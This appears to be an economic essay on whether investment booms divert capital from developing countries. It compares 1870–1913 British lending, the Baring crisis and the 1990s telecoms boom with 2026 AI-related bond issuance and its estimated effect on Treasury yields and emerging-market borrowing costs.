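Between 1870 and 1913, British home investment and foreign lending moved in opposite directions, in waves lasting around twenty years. Alec Cairncross described these waves in *Home and Foreign Investment* (1953). Net lending abroad was about 7% of national income in the early 1870s and again around 1890. It fell to roughly 1% to 2% in the late 1870s and around 1900, then reached about 9% in 1913. Home investment was close to 10% of national income around 1900 and about 6% or 7% in 1913.

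The inverse relation between home and foreign investment looks like the best historical evidence that a boom at home draws capital away from foreign borrowers. The economist Brinley Thomas notes that no critic has been able to refute the relation, at least for these years, but its cause is disputed.

Home investment and lending abroad moved in opposite directions partly because savings invested at home could not also be lent abroad. But between 1900 and 1913, lending abroad rose by seven or eight percentage points of national income while home investment fell by only three or four, so roughly half the extra lending must have come from higher saving.

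If home booms caused the falls in foreign lending, the home boom should have started first and interest rates should have risen as builders outbid foreign governments for savings. Neither happened in the 1890s. Lending had already fallen after Argentina, Australia and other borrowers collapsed in 1890–91, and British housebuilding did not peak until towards the end of the decade. Yields on British government bonds fell to some of their lowest levels ever in the mid-1890s. Savers had become less willing to buy foreign bonds, and low interest rates probably helped the builders. The fall in lending in the mid-1870s also coincided with trouble abroad, including a run of defaults in 1874.

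Crowding out is more plausible around 1900. Home investment was at its height, the British government was borrowing for the Boer War, and yields were rising. Lending abroad stayed low for several years. But the war and the building boom overlapped almost completely, so their effects on foreign lending can't be separated. Deficits and AI spending present the same problem in 2026.

Economists have offered other explanations:

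- Thomas emphasised migration. When Europeans left in large numbers, they needed houses, railways and towns in America instead of in Britain, and capital went with them. When fewer left, Britain had to house them. On this view neither kind of investment displaced the other, because both followed the people.
- Some historians thought that the causes lay within each country and that the British and American building cycles offset each other mostly by chance.
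- Cairncross pointed to the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. Lending should rise when food and raw materials become more expensive, because the countries that sell them become better investments. This worked for the 1890s and 1900s, but in the 1880s lending was heavy while the borrowers' terms of trade got worse. Clemens and Williamson found no sign that changes in the terms of trade steered British money.

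Migration seems the most convincing of the three explanations, but it accounts for the swings between Britain and the New World much better than for events in India or Africa, where few British emigrants settled. It also has no obvious counterpart today, since the engineers who move to where the AI companies are don't number in the millions.

### The Baring crisis

After the defaults of the 1820s, Argentina gradually began borrowing again, and Baring Brothers resumed lending there. By 1890 the bank held Argentine securities that it could not sell, and in November it was close to failure. The Bank of England persuaded a group of private banks to guarantee Barings' debts before the markets knew how bad its position was. The rescue worked, and the British economy suffered little.

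Argentina and its neighbours suffered much more than other emerging markets during the Baring crisis. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2008), in *The Baring Crisis and the Great Latin American Meltdown of the 1890s*, used more than 15,000 observations to compare borrowing costs across emerging markets. During the crisis, Latin American yield spreads rose by over 200 basis points relative to the rest of the world, even after controlling for each country's economy, trade and politics. Bad local conditions alone therefore do not explain why lenders charged more. Spreads elsewhere did not rise in the same way, and Mitchener and Weidenmier call the crisis regional, not global. A sell-off by European investors may explain the pattern.

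A rise of two percentage points is ten times the 0.2-point rise that the two-region model gives for this year's extra AI investment. A government that refinanced £10 million of bonds at the higher spread would have paid another £200,000 a year. New lending to the region also largely stopped, and many governments could not have borrowed at any reasonable interest rate.

British investors had financed a boom in Argentina, and they left when it collapsed, not because a boom in Britain drew their money out. Railways had brought Argentina a great deal of capital, and the damage came when the lending ended. A test would need to cover both the boom and the bust to count that damage and the railways that remained.

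Argentina and the United States, which had its own financial crisis in the early 1890s, both took years to recover. Bent (2022), in *Recoveries from Financial Crises*, finds that sustained American growth returned only when wheat prices surged in 1897. Fears that the United States would give up gold for silver also drove capital out in the mid-1890s. But as Bordo and Eichengreen point out, it kept its currency convertible and the reversal did not last, unlike in Latin America. British lending eventually returned on a larger scale, and about 60% of the capital Britain exported between 1870 and 1914 left after 1894.

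### Where the asset stands

The railway booms suggest that the direction of capital depends mostly on where companies build. Building a line in Lancashire kept British savings in Britain and, in the crisis, drew in some Russian money too, while building one in Argentina sent British savings abroad. Most of today's data centres are in rich countries, above all the United States, so on this reasoning the AI boom should draw capital towards them. When an American company builds in Malaysia instead, capital flows out of the United States, as it flowed from Britain to Argentina.

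However, Britain in 1847 was paying for its railway mania mainly out of its own savings, whereas the United States was already running a large current account deficit before the AI boom began. A closer parallel is the United States after the Civil War, a fast-growing country that borrowed in London to build railways at home and competed there with Argentina, Australia and India for capital. Many poorer places got little, which Clemens and Williamson attribute to higher returns in America.

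If poor countries received little capital before 1914 because investments there earned low returns, an AI boom has less capital to draw away from them now. But many emerging markets have since come to depend on foreign bondholders. Brazil and Indonesia have more to lose from a change in investors' tastes than India did in 1885, when the poorest countries in Clemens and Williamson's study received very little foreign lending.

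Railway investors also had to build abroad to reach distant farmland. A railway to carry Argentine wheat had to start on the Argentine plains, whereas a data centre in Virginia can serve Buenos Aires. Some companies will still build data centres abroad for cheap electricity or because governments want data kept at home. But because data centres don't have to be near the places they serve, a boom in building them is likely to send much less capital abroad than the railways did after 1870.

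## What did the telecoms and dot-com boom do to emerging markets?

In the second half of the 1990s, American companies spent heavily on computers, software and fibre-optic cable, and investors paid high prices for almost any share connected with the internet. As with today's data centres, much of the equipment was in the United States, which was already borrowing from abroad. The period is far better documented than the railway booms, but Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and Russia had financial crises during it, so money would have left emerging markets in 1997 and 1998 even without the boom.

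### The boom in figures

| Year | US technology investment ($bn) | US current account (% of GDP) | FDI into the US ($bn) | Net private flows to developing countries ($bn) | Emerging-market spread, year end (basis points) | Ten-year US yield, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 254 | −1.5 | 60 | 208 | – | 6.6 |
| 1996 | 279 | −1.6 | 80 | 228 | – | 6.4 |
| 1997 | 317 | −1.7 | 100 | 76 | – | 6.4 |
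| 1998 | 349 | −2.5 | 170 | 53 | – | 5.3 |
| 1999 | 396 | −3.3 | 280 | 96 | 751 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 451 | −4.3 | 310 | 51 | 735 | 6.0 |
| 2001 | 424 | −3.8 | 160 | 39 | 728 | 5.0 |
| 2002 | 389 | −4.4 | 70 | 86 | 725 | 4.6 |
| 2003 | 398 | −4.8 | 50 | – | 403 | 4.0 |

The technology figures come from a US government series that DBnomics reproduces as *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. The current account figures come from a South African Reserve Bank compilation, and the spreads come from IMF (2004) tables. The FDI and Treasury columns are rounded.

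The figures for flows to developing countries come from the *Trade and Development Report, 2003* (2003) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. They include flows to the former Soviet bloc and to South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which the IMF now counts as advanced economies.

American technology investment rose by 78% between 1995 and 2000. Computers were getting cheaper, so the volume of equipment and software rose faster, to about 2.6 times its 1995 level. This spending peaked at about 4.4% of US GDP. Its share was similar in 2025, when it totaled $1,381 billion according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026).

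The current account deficit widened by 2.7% of GDP over the same five years, while technology investment rose by only about 1.1% of GDP. Much of the rest of the widening came from households, which saved less as their shares rose in value. The federal government went from deficit to surplus, which on its own would have narrowed the current account deficit.

FDI into the United States grew about fivefold, but the figures exaggerate how much money arrived, because many of the European companies buying American ones paid with their own shares. When the British mobile operator Vodafone bought AirTouch for about $60 billion in 1999, the United States recorded a large inflow of FDI. But AirTouch's shareholders received mostly Vodafone shares, which counted as an outflow, so the deal moved little saving across the Atlantic.

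In the table, annual technology investment in the United States rose by $171 billion between 1996 and 2000, and net private flows to developing countries fell by $177 billion. The two amounts are close mostly by coincidence, although they make it look as if capital moved from poor countries to rich ones.

### Where the money left

Foreign banks had made large short-term dollar loans to Asian companies. When Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate in July 1997, these debts became harder to repay from income in local currency. Banks refused to renew the loans, and the panic spread to Indonesia and South Korea. In August 1998 Russia devalued and defaulted on part of its debt. The average spread on emerging markets' dollar bonds then reached 1,631 basis points, which was still the record in mid-2004.

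UNCTAD's figures for developing economies, which here leave out the former Soviet bloc, show how the fall in flows was distributed.

| Net private flows ($bn) | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developing economies | 208 | 39 | 18 | 52 |
| *By type* | | | | |
| FDI | 97 | 128 | 126 | 110 |
| Portfolio investment | 82 | −4 | 10 | −40 |
| Bank loans and other | 29 | −85 | −117 | −18 |
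| *By region* | | | | |
| Asia | 123 | −45 | −18 | 70 |
| Latin America | 65 | 63 | 51 | 2 |
| Africa | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Middle East and Turkey | 10 | 10 | −19 | −25 |

Three-quarters of the fall in capital flows to emerging markets between 1996 and 2000 was in Asia, and most of that was bank lending. Flows to Asia had turned negative by 1998, two years before American technology investment peaked. Latin America received $50 billion or more in every year of the boom, and its inflows dried up only after the boom ended. If the boom had been drawing capital away, Latin America should have lost inflows too, because it was close to the United States and borrowed in dollars, and it had no crisis on the Asian scale.

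Much of the further decline in 2000 was due to a steep rise in the price of oil. Exporters placed their extra income abroad, which counts as a private outflow. The IMF reported in 2001 that net private flows to emerging markets that did not export fuel had fallen by only $5 billion in 2000.

Some borrowers also wanted less money. Many Asian economies had large trade surpluses after the crisis and used them to pay off bank loans. At the end of 2000 China's spread was 160 basis points, Thailand's 173 and Malaysia's 237, against an average of 735. American technology companies had probably not priced out borrowers who could raise money that cheaply but were still reducing their debts. In 1998, by contrast, spreads were very high and lenders withdrew.

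Lending to emerging markets had also become less profitable. UNCTAD calculates that in 1995 average short-term interest rates in 14 emerging markets were 30 percentage points above those of the G7, the seven largest rich economies. The gap was about 8 points at the end of the century and less than 5 in 2001. Many countries had also let their currencies float, so investors collecting the higher interest could no longer count on a fixed exchange rate.

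### Did foreigners come for American growth?

The best-known case for growth as the cause of the American deficit is by Engel and Rogers, in *The U.S. Current Account Deficit and the Expected Share of World Output* (2006). In their model, households that expect their country to get richer relative to others spend some of the future income now and borrow it from abroad. The size of the deficit depends on one comparison:

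current account / net output = 1 − (expected long-run share of world output / current share)

Net output is GDP minus investment and government spending, the amount left for households to consume or the country to export. The long-run share is an average of the current share and all expected future shares, with distant years counting for less.

In 2004 the United States produced about 44% of the advanced countries' net output. If Americans expected that share to average about 47% in the long run, the ratio of the expected share to the current one would be 1.07, and the country should run a deficit of 7% of net output, which is roughly what it did. That expectation is modest, since the share would have to rise to about 47% over 25 years and then a little further.

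The model explains the size of the deficit better than its timing. Households that learn good news about the future should raise their spending at once, so the deficit should start large and then shrink. The American deficit instead grew for a decade. Engel and Rogers first tried a statistical model in which people gradually worked out that American growth had changed, but it predicted large deficits too early.

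Engel and Rogers had more success with surveys of professional forecasters. In December 1993, forecasters expected the United States to produce about 41% of the G7's GDP in 2004, almost the same as its share then. The actual figure was 44.7%. Forecasters raised their expectations gradually. In 1995 they expected no gain in the American share by 2004, and in 1998 they expected a gain of 2.9%. When Engel and Rogers put each year's forecasts into the formula, its predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in the actual deficit.

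This evidence is weaker than the 95% suggests. It rests on about eleven yearly observations of two series that both trended in one direction, a problem that also affected the early work on Latin America. The deficit rose by only 0.64 points for each point the model predicted, and the estimates imply a deficit of 2% of net output even when forecasters expected no relative gain. Forecasters may also have become more optimistic because foreign money was raising the growth they saw.

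The model also has little bearing on investment such as laying cable. It subtracts investment from output, so the borrowing pays for consumption, and the model tests whether people spent in anticipation of growth. It also leaves out emerging markets, an assumption Engel and Rogers call "heroic". They admit it is a puzzle that the emerging economies of East Asia were lending, since countries whose share of world output is rising ought to borrow. They cite the economist Ben Bernanke's suggestion that these countries were saving in case of another crisis like that of 1997.

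Other economists give growth a smaller role. Hunt and Rebucci (2003), in *The U.S. Dollar and the Trade Deficit*, used the IMF's model of the world economy and found that faster productivity growth could account for only part of the dollar's strength and part of the trade deficit in the late 1990s. To match the rest, they had to add a fall in the return that investors demanded on American assets. In the published version, they describe this fall as a shift in investors' preferences, possibly set off by the productivity growth itself.

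Kraay and Ventura (2005), in *The Dot-Com Bubble, the Bush Deficits, and the U.S. Current Account*, argue that foreigners bought American shares in the late 1990s and that after 2000 they bought the debt of a government that was cutting taxes. That would explain why the current account deficit was larger in 2003 than at the height of the boom. Engel and Rogers accept that the tax cuts may be the better explanation for the years after 2000.

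### How much each explanation covers

None of these papers estimates how much of the inflow was due to growth and how much to crisis, but the balances of other regions allow a rough estimate. Based on GDP at the time, the American deficit widened by about $95 billion between 1996 and 1998, and by about $210 billion between 1998 and 2000.

| Change in current account ($bn) | 1996–98 | 1998–2000 |
|---|---|---|
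| United States | −95 | −210 |
| Developing Asia | +148 | −32 |
| Latin America | −51 | +43 |
| Middle East and Turkey | −29 | +88 |
| Africa | −12 | +24 |
| Former Soviet bloc | −18 | +55 |

Between 1996 and 1998 Asia's balance improved by much more than the American balance worsened, so the Asian crisis could account for all of the American change. Between 1998 and 2000 Asia's surplus shrank while the American deficit grew faster than before. The crisis therefore explains at most about a third of the growth in the American deficit from 1996 to 2000.

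Growth cannot explain all of the remaining two-thirds. The improvement in 1998–2000 was largest in the Middle East and the former Soviet bloc, where higher oil prices brought windfalls. The United States imports oil, so higher prices would have widened its deficit even without a technology boom.

### What American interest rates did

The dollar should strengthen whether foreign investors are seeking growth or fleeing a crisis, but the two cases should move Treasury yields in opposite directions. Expected growth raises both yields and share prices. Investors fleeing a crisis buy Treasury bonds, which lowers yields, while spreads on emerging-market debt widen.

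A flight to safety fits the period from mid-1997 to October 1998, when the ten-year Treasury yield fell from above 6% to about 4.5% and emerging-market spreads reached their record. By January 2000 the yield had risen to about 6.7%, American share prices had soared, and spreads had fallen by more than half from their peak. That looks like the effect of growth, although some of these changes came from the panic fading and some from the Federal Reserve raising its short-term rate.

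Ordinary yields also include expected inflation, which was falling. The Treasury's first ten-year inflation-protected bond, sold in January 1997, had a coupon of 3.375%, and the one it sold in January 2000 paid 4.25%. The market was new and small, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that real interest rates rose by about 0.9 percentage points during the boom.

Equipment spending explains only a little of that rise. Technology investment in the United States grew by about 0.5% of world GDP between 1995 and 2000. In the two-region model, this would raise the interest rate by about 0.25 percentage points, if saving and investment together respond by 2% of GDP to each percentage point change in the rate. Expected growth, spending by people whose shares had risen, and the Federal Reserve's decisions probably account for most of the rest.

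The crises largely hid this increase from emerging markets, because investors seeking safety bought Treasuries and held their yields down. The average ten-year yield was lower in 2000 than in 1996. Borrowing was expensive for a country like Brazil because of its spread over Treasuries, which was 748 basis points at the end of 2000 and reflected a history of defaults and devaluations.

### The telecoms money that went to developing countries

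In July 1998, a few weeks before Russia's default, Brazil broke up its state telephone company, Telebrás, and sold it for about $19 billion. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian companies bought regional networks. The American company MCI paid about $2.3 billion for Embratel, the long-distance carrier. The telecoms boom that led other companies to lay cable in Virginia was also much of the reason these buyers invested in Brazil.

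Such deals were common. Izaguirre (1999), in *Private Participation in Telecommunications*, used the World Bank's database of private infrastructure projects to count more than 500 projects in over ninety developing economies between 1990 and 1998, with investment commitments of $214 billion. About two-thirds of the money went into expanding and modernising networks, so buyers presumably paid most of the rest to governments for companies and licences.

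The World Bank's *Financing Information and Communication Infrastructure Needs in the Developing World* (2005) puts total private telecoms investment in developing countries at more than $210 billion for 1992–2002. This is only slightly more than Izaguirre's figure for a shorter period, possibly because it leaves out payments to governments. Over those years, 66 developing countries, 14 of them in Sub-Saharan Africa, attracted private telecoms investment worth more than 5% of GDP.

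Some of this money was domestic, so it can't be compared directly with the capital flows in the first table. But FDI in developing economies, which includes the foreign part, rose from $82 billion in 1995 to $133 billion in 1999, while FDI into the United States was also booming. Telecoms companies became more ambitious in rich and poor countries at the same time, and the American boom probably increased telecoms investment in emerging markets. It could still have reduced funding for other borrowers, such as a Brazilian shoe factory whose lenders preferred technology shares.

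Investment in telecoms peaked worldwide in 2000 and then fell. The decline was milder in developing countries, whose share of the total rose from 21% in 1992 to 46% in 2002, according to an article published by Tudor Rose. By 2003 telecoms investment with private participation in developing countries had fallen back to its 1996 level, the World Bank found. Private investment in all infrastructure had fallen to its 1994 level of almost $50 billion, according to the World Bank's *Private Infrastructure* (2004).

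Part of this fall may be the clearest case of diversion of the episode. The British and German governments raised around $80 billion in 2000 by auctioning licences for a new generation of mobile phones. European operators borrowed heavily to buy them, then had to cut their debts, which left less to spend in Latin America. But the money had gone to European treasuries, and the harm to developing countries came after the boom had peaked.

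### The crash

American share prices fell by 43% between the end of 1999 and the end of 2002, on the index the IMF uses. Emerging-market shares fell by 40% in dollars, with most of the loss in 2000, when they fell by 32%, compared with 14% in the United States. Shares in South Korea and Taiwan, which supplied chips and electronics to the boom, fell by more than 40% that year.

Capital did not return to emerging markets as soon as the boom ended, which it should have done if the boom had been drawing it away. Net private flows to developing countries fell to $39 billion in 2001, their lowest level of the period. Latin America's net inflow fell from $35 billion in 2001 to $2 billion in 2002, when its international bond sales halved. These declines came even though the Federal Reserve cut its short-term rate from 6.5% at the start of 2001 to 1.75% at the end of the year, and to 1% by mid-2003.

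The average spread barely moved in these years, but only because it combined two opposite trends.

| Spread at year end (basis points) | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 702 | 888 | 981 | 518 |
| Other emerging markets | 791 | 523 | 444 | 248 |
| Argentina | 770 | 5,363 | 6,342 | 5,485 |
| Brazil | 748 | 864 | 1,460 | 459 |
| Mexico | 391 | 306 | 329 | 201 |
| Russia | 1,172 | 669 | 478 | 257 |

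Russia, which was earning more from oil, could borrow much more cheaply while the technology industry was collapsing. Brazil paid more because investors feared the outcome of its 2002 election. UNCTAD blames the generally high spreads on the fall in American shares, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the crises in Turkey and Argentina. It also notes that lenders distinguished sharply between countries.

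Argentina had fixed the peso at one dollar in 1991. When the dollar rose in the late 1990s, the peso rose with it, and Argentine goods became expensive abroad. Brazil, Argentina's main neighbour, let its currency fall in January 1999, which made Argentine goods even less competitive. The economy shrank, tax revenue fell short, and the government had to keep refinancing its dollar debt at rising interest rates. It defaulted in December 2001 and gave up the peg soon afterwards. By the end of 2002 a dollar cost 3.36 pesos, so an Argentine company with a debt of $1 million owed 3.36 million pesos instead of 1 million.

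The American boom contributed here by strengthening the dollar, but other causes seem to have mattered more, since Hong Kong kept its dollar peg through the same years, with large reserves to defend it. The default also came after a year of falling American interest rates, but a drop of about one percentage point in Treasury yields does little to help a government whose spread has risen by 46 percentage points.

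### The return of foreign money

Capital returned to emerging markets in 2003. The IMF's *Financial Market Update* (2003) attributed investors' growing taste for riskier assets to abundant liquidity, strong growth, low inflation and borrowers' improving credit. The average emerging-market spread fell from 725 basis points to 403 within the year. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2004) described a "quest for yield" and a surge in emerging-market bond sales. Spreads kept falling, to below 200 basis points in the first half of 2007, and private flows grew to several times their 2002 level.

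An emerging-market government borrowing at the average spread over ten-year Treasury bonds would have paid about 14% interest at the end of 1999 and a little over 8% at the end of 2003. Lower Treasury yields account for about 2.2 percentage points of the drop and narrower spreads for about 3.5.

This is the period's best evidence that emerging markets attract more capital when the United States attracts less. Low returns in America sent investors abroad, as they had in 1990 and 1991. But the money didn't arrive until two years after the crash, when China was growing fast and oil and metal prices were rising. Those conditions would have attracted investors to Brazil or Russia anyway.

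By 2002, developing countries as a group were saving more than they invested. Their combined current account had moved from a deficit of $78 billion in 1996 to a surplus of $104 billion. Their central banks added $178 billion to their foreign reserves that year, much of it presumably in US government debt. UN economists estimate that developing countries transferred a net $192 billion abroad in 2002, including interest and profits paid to foreigners. The US current account deficit continued to grow, reaching nearly 6% of GDP in 2006. Capital therefore flowed from developing to rich countries on a larger scale after the technology boom than during it, mostly because governments were saving.

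### Who kept the networks

The companies that had paid for the networks often lost them. WorldCom, which had merged with MCI, went bankrupt in 2002. In 2004 its successor sold its stake in Embratel to the Mexican company Telmex for $400 million, about a sixth of what MCI had paid. The Indian company Reliance bought FLAG Telecom, a bankrupt operator of undersea cables, for about $200 million. Another Indian company, VSNL, agreed in 2004 to pay $130 million for a worldwide cable network that had cost the American conglomerate Tyco more than $2 billion.

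Shareholders and lenders in rich countries had in effect subsidised the Indian and Mexican buyers. The cables still had most of their useful lives left, which would not be true of the servers in a bankrupt data centre.

Telecoms construction also continued in developing countries after the Western investors left. The World Bank infers from the continued spread of phones that local finance, reinvested profits and companies from other developing countries replaced them. In 2003 companies from developing countries were the most active sponsors of new projects. Commitments to telecoms projects in low- and middle-income countries reached $78.1 billion in 2008 (Izaguirre and Jett 2009, *Investment Commitments to Telecommunications Continued at Peak Levels in 2008*).

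Customers gained a great deal. The number of mobile subscribers worldwide rose from 11 million in 1990 to 1.16 billion in 2002, when Africa had 37 million mobile lines and 22 million fixed ones. Burkina Faso had fewer than 7,000 telephones outside its capital in 1990. About 15 years later, more than half of the people outside the capital had mobile coverage, although many could not afford a phone. The World Bank found that competition between operators lowered prices by as much as 20%, so the gains depended partly on whether governments had allowed competition.

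The six largest private investors in African mobile networks also did well, making about $800 million of profit on $7 billion of revenue in 2003.

The internet was slower to reach poor countries. Africa had perhaps one user for every 100 people in the early 2000s. Cable capacity between Africa and the United States was less than a three-hundredth of that between Europe and the United States, although Africa's trade with the United States was more than a tenth of Europe's. Phone masts have to stand near their customers, so African users kept them whatever happened to the owners. But most of the cable companies had connected places that were already rich, and the cables stayed there when their owners changed.

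## Has the AI boom raised developing countries' borrowing costs?

Borrowing in dollars became more expensive in 2026. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds was about 4.3% in the early months of the year and 4.5% in early summer, according to the Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). It passed 5.3% in October and then fell to 5.1%. A developing country that sells dollar bonds pays the Treasury yield plus a spread, so its costs rose too unless its spread narrowed by as much. It is harder to tell how much of the rise in Treasury yields came from AI.

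### How much interest-rate risk the companies are selling

Hyperscalers tend to issue very long bonds. Alphabet sold a £1 billion 100-year bond, and investors placed £9.5 billion of orders for it, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026).

When yields rise, a 30-year bond loses roughly twice as much value as a ten-year one, so economists count $100 of 30-year bonds as about $200 of "ten-year equivalents". In February the Dallas Fed (2026) reported that Wall Street expected companies to issue about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026. It put these at up to $360 billion of ten-year equivalents, about an eighth of the interest-rate risk that the US Treasury would sell. By June Srini Ramaswamy, an economist at the Dallas Fed, put the share at roughly 15%, according to Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples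 through inflation-hit Treasury market*.

The Treasury is still selling about seven times as much risk as the AI companies. But it was already selling enormous amounts when yields were lower, so we need to look at what changed to explain a rise. Hyperscalers' share of the world's new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% in 2024 to 10%, according to *IMF发出最严重警告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

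### Yields on the days of bond sales

AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, has measured how Treasury yields change when hyperscalers sell bonds. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) summarises the work, by AMRO economists Leilei Lu and Fan Xia. They used daily data from January 2023 to October 2026 and identified the days on which Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle announced new bonds. They excluded two bond exchanges by Microsoft and two announcements that coincided with major economic data, which left 14 deals. They then compared the change in yields on those days with the change on all other days.

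| Measure | Extra rise on announcement days (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 3.8 |
| Ten-year yield after expected inflation | 3.1 |
| Term premium | 2.5 |
| Expected inflation | No clear effect |
| Expected short-term rates | No clear effect |

A large supply of long bonds should produce this pattern. Investors want more compensation for holding long debt, while their expectations about inflation and Federal Reserve policy hardly change. Lu and Xia suggest that the rise in real yields may also reflect market expectations of how much investment the AI boom will need.

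Together, the 14 deals probably added far less than 53 basis points to the ten-year yield, which is the total if none of these increases faded (14 × 3.8). Even 53 basis points would be only about half of the yield's rise in 2026, and some of the deals came earlier. AMRO cites BIS research suggesting that the effect is short-lived. One plausible reason is that the banks handling a sale often sell Treasuries to protect themselves until they have placed the new bonds, then buy the Treasuries back.

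The timing of the deals also inflates the estimate a little. The Treasury yield rose by about 100 basis points over roughly 150 trading days in 2026, or about 0.7 basis points a day. It would have risen by about that much per day around deals in those months even if the deals had no effect.

AMRO's method may also understate the effect, because investors usually know that a big sale is coming and yields may have risen before the announcement. The method would miss the effect of a company raising its spending plans for the next three years, too. On balance, the study is decent evidence that AI bonds move Treasury yields by a few basis points at a time, but weak evidence about how much of the 2026 rise they explain.

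### What happened when investors lost faith in AI

If hopes for AI were holding yields up, yields should fall when those hopes fade. This happened on 15 October 2026, when ten-year yields fell by nine basis points to 5.10% and 30-year yields by ten to 5.43%, according to Yardeni's (2026) *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. They fell even though two inflation reports had just come in higher than expected, which would normally have pushed yields up.

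Three weeks later, AI shares sold off again after the US midterm elections because investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. The economist Robin Brooks, who calls this a natural experiment, found in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that the ten-year forward yield did not fall that week. This yield is the rate that markets imply today for a ten-year loan starting ten years from now. Brooks concludes that long-term yields are high because investors fear the US government's growing debt, and that AI has little to do with it.

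Neither episode isolates AI's effect on yields. When shares fall sharply, investors often move into Treasuries for safety, which would have lowered yields in October even if AI had never raised them. In November, a jobs report released the same week showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs when forecasters expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by five basis points on the news, which could have hidden a fall caused by AI.

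The forward yield is also unlikely to show the effect of the build-out, because a five-year construction boom should raise interest rates during those five years and have little effect on a loan that runs from 2036 to 2046. Brooks's result still counts against the idea that AI explains the rise in very distant rates, which has worried governments most.

Bond yields have also moved in different directions around the release of new AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term Treasury yields fell by about ten basis points around the typical release of a proprietary model and rose by about ten around the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. There was no clear pattern when both kinds were pooled.

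### Company borrowing or government borrowing

An earlier post, *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026), makes a simpler argument from the national accounts. During the dot-com boom, American companies outside finance went from saving more than they invested to borrowing heavily, and for a few years their borrowing matched the whole current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still saving more than they invested, and the government was the big borrower.

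This is a good reason to doubt that AI is the main cause, but it considers the level of companies' saving rather than the change in it. Companies that cut their net saving from $550 billion a year to $400 billion are still net savers, and they leave $150 billion less for other borrowers. The free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell by almost exactly $150 billion in the year to September 2026. Brooks's data also end in March, before much of the year's borrowing.

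Yardeni's firm takes the opposite view, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition*. Over twelve months, private foreign investors bought a net $390 billion of American corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds. Companies sold so many bonds that their borrowing costs should have risen relative to the Treasury's, but they hardly did. Treasury yields rose instead, which Yardeni's analysts call classic crowding out.

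But a loss of confidence in the US government would produce the same pattern. If investors sold Treasuries because of the deficit and put the money into Microsoft's bonds, Treasury yields would rise and corporate spreads would stay narrow.

Other market evidence points to a modest effect:

- BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* found slightly weaker demand at auctions of long Treasuries, measured by bids received for each dollar of bonds on offer. The bank calls this crowding "at the margin". But the Swiss bank Julius Baer found that the auctions were still going smoothly, according to Pound Sterling Live.
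- The extra yield on 30-year corporate bonds over ten-year ones has risen for hyperscalers and fallen for most other companies outside finance, as PIMCO showed in a June article on Advisor Perspectives (2026). If the flood of long bonds were hurting every long-term borrower, the others should have had to pay more as well.
- MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that AI debt affects Treasuries most when investors see the two as close substitutes. Spreads on many hyperscalers' bonds have been creeping up towards normal investment-grade levels, so the resemblance is weakening.

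MSCI's point is less reassuring for investment-grade emerging markets such as Mexico or Indonesia, because as hyperscalers' bonds look less like Treasuries, they look more like the bonds these countries issue.

### Estimates of AI's share

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026 treats AI as a minor or possible cause of higher yields. According to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*, the IMF attributed the rise in ten-year yields since the war began to higher expected short-term rates and a higher term premium. It linked the term premium most clearly to persistent deficits and heavy government debt, and added that AI-related bonds may be competing with government bonds for investors. Marc Seidner, a chief investment officer at PIMCO, went a little further, saying AI issuance was now large enough to compete with government debt, but he did not consider it the main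 reason for higher yields.

Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, ranking it behind inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Most of that fifth came from expectations of faster growth, so by ING's estimate AI companies' bond sales explain less than a tenth of the rise.

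Slater, an economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that if AI had caused a third of the rise in the ten-year yield since February, it might have lowered US GDP by 0.1%. Slater assumed the one-third share to show how large the damage could be. In the firm's model, a rise of one percentage point in the yield lowers US GDP by 0.1% to 0.3%. The total rise was about one point, so a third of it would lower GDP by 0.03% to 0.1%, and Slater quoted the top of that range.

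The estimates can be put side by side by assuming that the Treasury yield rose by one full point in 2026.

| Source | Basis | AI's effect on the ten-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Yields during an AI sell-off | Close to zero |
| AMRO | Yields on 14 announcement days | 0.04 per deal, 0.5 at the very most |
| ING | Strategists' judgement | 0.2 |
| Two-region model | Extra demand for saving | 0.1 to 0.3 |
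| Oxford Economics | Assumption for illustration | 0.33 |

The best guess seems to be an increase of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. The agreement between ING's estimate and the two-region model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's result depends on how strongly saving and investment respond to interest rates, which nobody knows well.

### European yields

American technology companies have also been borrowing in euros, and now account for close to a tenth of new euro corporate bonds, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. This matters to countries such as Senegal and Ivory Coast, which sell some of their bonds in euros.

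*Big tech, big debt* (Vaz Cruz, 2026) is a blog post that the European Central Bank published in August. Yicai reports that Vaz Cruz found the euro market adapting well but warned that such large and concentrated debt sales could make it harder for other companies to raise money and might affect government bonds.

The yield on French ten-year bonds rose from about 3.7% to nearly 5% in the six months to early November. It would be rash to blame much of this on AI, because France's public debt is 119% of GDP, its deficit is more than 5% of GDP, and it was heading into difficult budget negotiations.

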